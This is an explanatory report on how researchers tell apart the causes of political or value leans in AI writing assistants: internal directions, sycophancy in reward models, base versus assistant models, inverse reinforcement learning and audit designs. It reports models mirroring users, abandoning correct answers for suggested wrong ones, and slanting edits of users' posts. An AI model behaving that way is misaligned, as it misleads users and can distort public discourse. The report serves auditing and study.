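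Even removing the direction cleanly might not separate mirroring of the user from the model's own political lean. Tam found the direction by looking at who wrote each tweet, so it might represent the user's party, the party of someone the model is quoting, or the position the model is about to argue. A researcher could tell the model that the user is conservative and then remove the direction. If the answers returned to those the model gives everyone else, the mirroring depended on the direction. If the model's usual lean disappeared as well, both probably depended on it.

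*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* studied cases where rewording a policy statement changed how strongly a model agreed with it. It copied activations from the run with the original wording into the run with the new one, which does not require a direction. Copying the outputs of middle and late layers, at the last position before the answer, did most to restore the original rating. This narrows down where the change is visible, but it is weaker evidence of its cause. By the late layers, the activations at that position largely determine the answer, so copying them would restore the original rating whatever had caused the change.

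### The same model before and after assistant training

A follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model by having both continue 84 sentence openings. The base model often took on a partisan voice. For example, it continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" as if it were the conservative think tank describing its own principles, while the assistant version described the organisation from outside and listed its positions. Scores along the partisan direction spanned 1.75 points for the base model and 0.40 for the assistant version.

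The assistant's average score was 0.169, slightly on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. An auditor who trusted the direction might have reported a hidden conservative lean. Tam broke the score down with a sparse autoencoder and found that 68% was a constant offset, which reflected where the congressional tweets used to build the autoencoder lay along the direction. Another 24% came from features, mostly a single one. The tweets that activated that feature most strongly covered many subjects but shared a format of numbered points, cited sources and formal language. Republicans wrote most of these tweets, so the model's habit of writing structured answers registered as a political lean.

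Tam also pushed both models along individual features. A feature linked to attacks on Joe Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", and one linked to progressive advocacy made it call them a moral imperative. The assistant described the programmes neutrally in both cases. Tam concludes that assistant training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output. The disconnection can only be partial, because in the earlier study pushing the assistant along the whole direction changed its positions.

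Tam suggests that models may look left-leaning in questionnaires because they must choose a side, whereas an open-ended prompt lets them present both. That may be true, but it does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B reversed so many anti-feminist posts when editing them, since editing did not force it to choose a side. A model that answers political questions neutrally can still have a political lean when it edits.

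### Removing agreement with the user

If a single direction in a model's activations causes it to mirror its users, removing that direction should stop the mirroring. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this on five reward models. They took questions where the user had suggested an answer, averaged the activations for replies that agreed with that answer, and subtracted the average for replies that disagreed. They then removed the resulting direction the same way Tam did.

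The method worked well for the bias against hedging, which is simpler. When the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the researchers removed a hedging direction, the average change for each model was under four points.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. A reward model should ignore a user's wrong suggestion when it would have chosen the right answer by itself, and accept a right suggestion when it would have chosen a wrong answer. The table shows how often AllenAI's reward model agreed with the user in each situation, before and after the removal.

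| Questions | Wrong suggestion, before | Wrong suggestion, after | Right suggestion, before | Right suggestion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| Academic subjects | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| General knowledge | 26.5% | 23.2% | 70.1% | 27.5% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |

If the direction represented only agreement with the user, removing it should have made the model agree less often with both right and wrong suggestions. On mathematics questions, however, the model agreed with wrong suggestions more often and with right ones far less often. The direction must also have carried something that helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones, at least on those questions.

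The results for the other reward models varied. Across all five models and four sets of questions, agreement with wrong suggestions fell in 17 of the 20 comparisons, but agreement with right suggestions also fell in 18. Fein and colleagues describe the effects as inconsistent and conclude that agreement with the user overlaps with useful signals in the activations. This makes sense, because a user's suggestion is often good evidence about the answer, so a reward model that ignored every suggestion would make more mistakes.

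The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could separate harmful from helpful agreement using the activations. It could not do so cleanly in any of the five models, so there may be no single direction for harmful agreement. These experiments changed how reward models score answers, and someone would have to train an assistant with the altered scores to find out whether it would mirror its users less.

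An internal reading can also depend on when the researcher takes it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, estimated which answer three open models favoured at successive points in their written reasoning. The models' tendency to accept a suggested answer changed as the reasoning went on. A researcher who examined only the start could therefore wrongly predict whether a model would agree with the user.

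In the same study, when Qwen-2.5-7B answered without reasoning, it abandoned a correct answer 38% of the time if the user suggested a wrong one, and 84% of the time if the wrong suggestion was attributed to a Stanford professor. Some of what looks like a wish to please the user may therefore be a more general deference to any answer the prompt recommends. A direction built only from users' suggestions would not distinguish the two.

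### When a direction might count as a value

A direction can control what a model writes without being a value the model holds. A researcher could probably find a direction that makes a model write in French, but that wouldn't show that the model values French. The partisan direction may likewise be part of the model's knowledge of how Republicans and Democrats write, which it needs to summarise a speech or imitate a politician, whatever its own leanings.

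Internal evidence would support a held value if the direction were active when nobody was pushing it, for all kinds of users and in many tasks, and if removing it eliminated the lean in every case. But after Tam's removals, some texts still leaned one way or the other. They also covered only political sentence completion, so they cannot show whether the direction affects how the model edits a post or polishes a letter.

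Retraining can show that a lean came from particular data, but that lean may still be a value the model holds. If removing the data eliminated the lean, the researcher would know how to prevent it in the next model, but would still need to test how widely it had persisted in the original one.

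## Which tests tell the causes apart

Few outsiders can retrain a model or inspect its internal activity. Most of the evidence about causes comes from simpler experiments, in which researchers changed the user, the instructions or the task and checked whether the lean changed too.

### What each intervention settled

| Case | Effect seen | Causes it left open | Intervention | Cause supported or excluded |
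|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts (Jakesch and colleagues) | Posts and opinions moved to the assistant's side | None for the gap between groups, because the researchers planted the lean | Gave one model two opposite hidden instructions | Supports an interface default and excludes a held value |
| Edited posts (Tsirtsis and colleagues) | Edits favoured feminism and went against atheism | Held value, mirroring, training skew | Split the posts by the author's side and added political lines to one model's prompt | Excludes mirroring as the whole explanation, and a held value on abortion for that model |
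| "Explain this post" (Tsirtsis and colleagues) | Grok's claims favoured the pro-life side | All four causes, and differences between the posts | Removed each of X's guidelines in turn | Supports an interface default |
| Opinion paragraphs (Röttger and colleagues) | Writers seemed more extreme and more confident | Mirroring, training skew, missing information | Gave the models more of the writer's own text | Supports missing information as part of the cause |
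| Political questionnaires (Törnberg and Schimmel) | Answers leaned left | Held value, mirroring, training skew | Changed the stated asker | Supports mirroring on top of a default lean, and excludes a held value behind the overall lean |
| Suggestions for Indian writers (Agarwal and colleagues) | Pizza and Christmas came first | Held value, training skew, interface default | Let the writer's text supply an Indian context | Excludes a held value behind those first suggestions |
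| Harmful answers from OLMo 2 (Xiao and Aranguri) | The model complied with requests it had once refused | Different parts of the training data | Removed suspect training pairs and retrained | Supports a training skew |

The clearest results come from studies in which researchers changed the suspected cause itself, such as X's guidelines or OLMo 2's training data.

None of the cases supports a held value, partly because a held value is much easier to exclude than to confirm. A single change of user or product that removes the lean excludes a held value, while a change that leaves the lean in place only makes one more likely. Suppose a researcher draws ten tasks at random from everything people use an assistant for, and the lean appears in all ten. At the 95% confidence level, the lean could still be absent from up to 26% of all tasks. If it appeared in all of sixty tasks, that limit would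 fall to about 5%.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, a researcher infers the reward function from the agent's actions.

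Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that new environments can remove from ambiguity that no environment can remove, which they call representational. An agent that values four situations at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will always act like one that values them at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because only the units and the zero point differ. An agent that values everything equally might act in any way, including exactly as the observed agent does, so no experiment can rule out indifference.

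The other kind of test is experimental. Imagine an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square called *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen its route. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In Amin and Singh's example, the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, so *y* must be rewarding too.

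That choice also shows roughly how rewarding *y* is. If each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by a fifth, a reward 11 steps away is worth about 9% of its full value (0.8¹¹), and one 4 steps away is worth about 41% (0.8⁴). An agent 11 steps from *x* and 4 steps from *y* would therefore choose *y* only if *y*'s reward were at least about 21% of *x*'s.

An experimenter who can design any environment needs only a few. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst situations, then offer the agent a choice between each remaining situation and a gamble on those two. If the agent switches to the gamble once the chance of the best outcome passes 30%, the situation is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. By contrast, when they simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares with rewards up to 10, the best method that used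 a single maze had a largest error on any square that averaged more than 5.

For a writing assistant, a new environment means a different user, task or product. An observer who has only the letters from one town and one app is like someone watching a single maze.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally, but writing assistants make mistakes. Some of the models that edited Twitter posts took sarcasm literally, and an observer who assumed every edit was optimal would have mistaken those errors for preferences.

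Even small mistakes about how an agent works can matter. The 21% in the maze example assumes that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth. If the reduction is actually a tenth, the same choice means that *y* is worth at least 48% as much as *x*.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study three common models of how goals produce behaviour. One assumes that the agent always acts optimally, and the other two allow it to choose worse actions some of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that under all three, a tiny error about how much the agent discounts later rewards, or about what each action leads to, can yield a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Even with the right model, optimising a reward function inferred in one environment may produce the wrong behaviour in another.

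These are worst-case results, and a typical error may do less harm. They also concern agents that pursue reward over a series of steps, which may not describe a program polishing a letter well. But anyone who infers an assistant's values from finished letters must also assume something about what the assistant's actions lead to, in this case how users respond to its suggestions. In the street-closure example, a wrong assumption about those responses made a value the assistant held look partly like mirroring.

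### A goal and its opposite

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines how much behaviour can reveal if we assume nothing about how rational the agent is. It divides an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the agent's behaviour, *p*(*R*), in every possible situation, but not *p* or *R* separately.

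For any planner *p*, there is an opposite planner −*p* that treats every goal as if it were reversed:

(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

If the opposite planner also has the opposite goal, the two reversals cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

Suppose one assistant wants car-free streets and pursues that goal sensibly. Another wants more cars but is so reliably self-defeating that everything it writes promotes car-free streets. Both would write the same things for every user, in every task and app, so we cannot tell them apart by testing them in new environments.

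Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity does not justify rejecting the self-defeating assistant, although most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for the self-defeating assistant is the program for the first assistant plus a short instruction to reverse both parts, so the two are about equally simple. Someone could invent a programming language in which one of them was much shorter, but reversing a sign would have to be hard in that language.

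Simplicity can also favour explanations that seem absurd. In one, the agent has no goal, and its planner produces the observed behaviour. In another, the agent's only goal is to perform the actions it performs. Both are about as simple as any explanation that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that a reasonable account of a person is more complex, because it has to specify each bias and its strength.

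An assistant, unlike a person, might have no goals. A model may have learned to produce text that favours car-free streets without aiming at anything, and an observer who preferred the simplest explanation would have no reason to attribute a goal to it.

The working definition of a held value avoids part of this problem because it concerns the outcomes a model's behaviour favours rather than what the model aims at. By that definition, the sensible and self-defeating assistants both favour car-free streets. The difference between their goals would matter if a developer improved the planner without changing the goal. The sensible assistant would then promote car-free streets more effectively, while the self-defeating one would start promoting cars.

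### Assumptions that break the tie

To choose between such explanations, an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and an observer can't get them from behaviour alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants, but some of them don't suit an AI assistant.

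The most useful assumption is that an agent is reasonably good at getting what it aims for. Researchers can test this with goals they assign. When Jakesch and colleagues told GPT-3 to argue for one side, most of its suggestions did. It seems reasonable to expect a model to pursue any goal of its own in the same way, though nobody can observe this directly. The assumption needs checking for each task, because GPT-5.4 argued against abandoning AI when told to agree with abandoning it.

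We also assume that people usually say what they want. That assumption is less safe for an assistant, because training also shapes what it says about itself. For the edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 between stated opinions and bias.

A third assumption is that someone who wants something at work also wants it at home. Assuming this about an assistant would be circular, because the tests are meant to determine whether its tendency persists across settings.

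Knowing how an agent reaches its decisions can replace some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, who calls rather than folds against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. If her decision procedure uses the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If it uses Bob's behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants him to win. Anyone reading the procedure must know what each part of it represents, which is hard to establish inside a language model.

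Some decisions do not depend on the cause. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. If every reward function in a group leads to the same decision, there is no need to know which one is correct. A council deciding how much to adjust for polished letters needs to know only the size of the shift, but a developer deciding whether to rewrite the prompt or retrain the model needs to know the cause.

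Skalse and colleagues also prove that further calculation cannot remove such ambiguity. If two explanations predict the same letters, they predict the same averages, word counts and anything else computed from them. Combining different kinds of data can help, which is the reason to run several tests.

### A sequence of tests

The tests below are ordered roughly by how hard it is to get the access they require, starting with the easiest. An auditor can stop once all the remaining causes would call for the same response. The table shows what each cause predicts about the lean. The training skew column describes a lean too narrow to count as a value, since a broad lean could be both a training skew and a value.

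| Test | Held value | Mirroring | Training skew | Interface default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the user's view | Stays the same | Follows the user | Usually stays | Usually stays within the product |
| Remove the product's instructions | Stays | Usually stays | Usually stays | Disappears if the instructions caused it |
| Change the task | Stays wherever there is room for it | Stays wherever the user's view is visible | Stays in some tasks | Stays where the default still applies |
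| Compare base and assistant models | Could appear in either | Mostly appears in the assistant | Appears in the base model if text caused it, or only in the assistant if raters did | Appears in neither, outside the product |
| Retrain without suspect data | Shrinks if those data caused it | Shrinks if those data rewarded agreement | Shrinks if those data caused it | Usually stays |
| Remove a direction inside the model | Disappears in every task if the value depends on it | Stops following the user if mirroring depends on it | Disappears in some tasks | May disappear, although the product caused it |

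### Tests with ordinary access

Anyone who can use an assistant can test how it responds to users with different views. The auditor submits the same draft many times and changes only what the request reveals about its author. As a control, some requests instead include an irrelevant fact of the same length.

An assistant that moderates everyone's opinions can produce a misleading average in this test. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of an assistant that moves each opinion *x* part of the way towards a neutral point *ν*:

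*y* = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

Suppose *m* is 0.8 and *ν* is 0.6, slightly on the supporting side. A supporter's post at 0.75 falls by 0.03, and an opponent's post at 0.25 rises by 0.07. If 80% of users are supporters, the average falls by 0.01, so the assistant appears to oppose the proposal even though its neutral point is slightly in favour. If 80% are opponents, the average rises by 0.05. Mirroring would instead move each group further towards its own side, so reporting the groups separately distinguishes mirroring from this pattern.

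The assistant may also respond to something that merely accompanies the user's view. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models a user's past choices, in which the value the user preferred always appeared with the same superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose a formal assistant that avoided harm over an informal one that put justice first. The models then had to predict whether this user would choose an informal assistant that avoided harm or a formal one that put justice first. On average, they predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, and the choice that matched the superficial feature the rest of the time.

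That study measured predictions about users, not edits to their writing. But an assistant that seems to mirror a user's politics might likewise be mirroring a writing style that often goes with those politics. The auditor can check by writing conservative opinions in a style typical of progressives, and vice versa.

To remove the product's instructions, the auditor has to know them, as with X's published template, or use the same model outside the product.

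Deleting one instruction at a time can miss a cause. If two instructions would each produce the whole lean on their own, deleting either one changes nothing, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Keeping or deleting each of the four guidelines in X's template gives 16 combinations, and Tsirtsis and colleagues tested five. That was enough because deleting one of the guidelines had a clear effect. If none of the deletions had mattered, the next step would have been to delete all four.

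Changing the task requires no further access, but the choice of tasks matters. A request to correct spelling leaves a model almost no room to favour anything, so the absence of a lean there is weak evidence about its values. A forced choice, as in a questionnaire, can create a lean. Summarising the plans for the street closure or drafting a reply to someone who objects to them is a more informative task.

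Changing the task can also alter several things at once. When Röttger and colleagues gave models a full paragraph instead of bullet points, the models had less to invent, but they also had a sample of the writer's style to follow. A researcher could separate these two effects by supplying a full set of reasons written in someone else's style.

### Tests that need the model or its training data

Comparing a base model with its assistant version requires both sets of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For most commercial assistants, only the developer has them. Even if both versions lean equally, the assistant may not have inherited its lean, because later training might have removed the original lean and the raters' preferences might have created a similar one. Testing versions saved partway through that training would show whether the lean ever disappeared.

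Retraining requires the data and a good deal of computing power. Its results can also be misleading when different parts of the data have the same effect. Suppose two collections of training examples each make a model favour upbeat prose. If the auditor removes only one, the other may preserve the preference, and the removed examples will seem to have had no effect. Removing both would correct the mistake, but the auditor would first have to suspect both.

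Removing a direction from a model's activations requires the weights but not the training data. An instruction in a system prompt also works through those activations. Removing a political direction might therefore stop Grok from acting on the sentence about mainstream narratives in X's system prompt, and an auditor who didn't know about the sentence would conclude that the lean was Grok's own. Researchers should remove the product's instructions before running this test.

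European law may give some outsiders more access. According to Tsirtsis and colleagues, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to give vetted researchers access to study systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document how they test general-purpose models, but it is unclear whether they must test for one-sided edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that either law will prevent the harm such edits could do.

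### Causes that do not add up

The calculation for the street closure assumed that each cause adds a fixed amount, but real causes can strengthen one another's effects. In this invented example, a product instruction and a training skew both push letters towards favouring the closure.

| Lean in points | Without the skew | With the skew |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0 | 6 |
| With the instruction | 4 | 16 |

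Removing the instruction lowers the lean from 16 to 6, which is 63% of it. Removing the skew lowers it from 16 to 4, or 75%. The two shares add up to 138%, because the instruction has more effect on a model that already leans that way. Let *I* be 1 when the instruction is present and 0 otherwise, and let *S* do the same for the skew:

lean = 4*I* + 6*S* + 6*IS*

The last 6 points appear only when both causes are present. One convention from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what each cause adds when it comes first and when it comes last. It gives 7 points to the instruction and 9 to the skew, for a total of 16. A different convention would divide the 6 shared points differently, and no experiment could show which division is right.

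Causes can also overlap, as the user's description and stated opinion did in the study by Fu and colleagues. Suppose the instruction and the skew overlapped completely, so that each produced 10 points alone and the two together still produced 10. Removing only one of them would then change nothing.

To detect these patterns, a researcher has to test the model with and without the skew, and test each version with and without the product's instruction. Outsiders usually can't build the version without the skew. They can run the instruction on another company's model instead, but that model will differ in more than the skew.

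A further complication arises when people read one another's edited posts. In a second part of their mathematical model, Tsirtsis and colleagues had each person in a social network combine their original opinion with the edited opinions of the people they follow. An assistant's bias then spreads from one person's posts to the next person's opinions. Suppose everyone uses the assistant, everyone gives the same weight *λ* to their original opinion, and everyone has equal influence overall. The long-run shift in average opinion is then the assistant's average bias on the original opinions multiplied by

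(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

If *λ* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.8, the bias grows by a factor of about 1.6. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60% using the assistant, opinions shifted in the long run by up to 8.9 times the average bias. Nobody has measured such a shift in real opinions.

The multiplier depends on how strongly the assistant biases each edit. Raising *m* from 0.8 to 0.9 halves that bias but increases the multiplier to about 1.9, so the long-run shift falls by only 41%. A cause responsible for half the bias in individual edits could therefore account for less than half of the change in public opinion.
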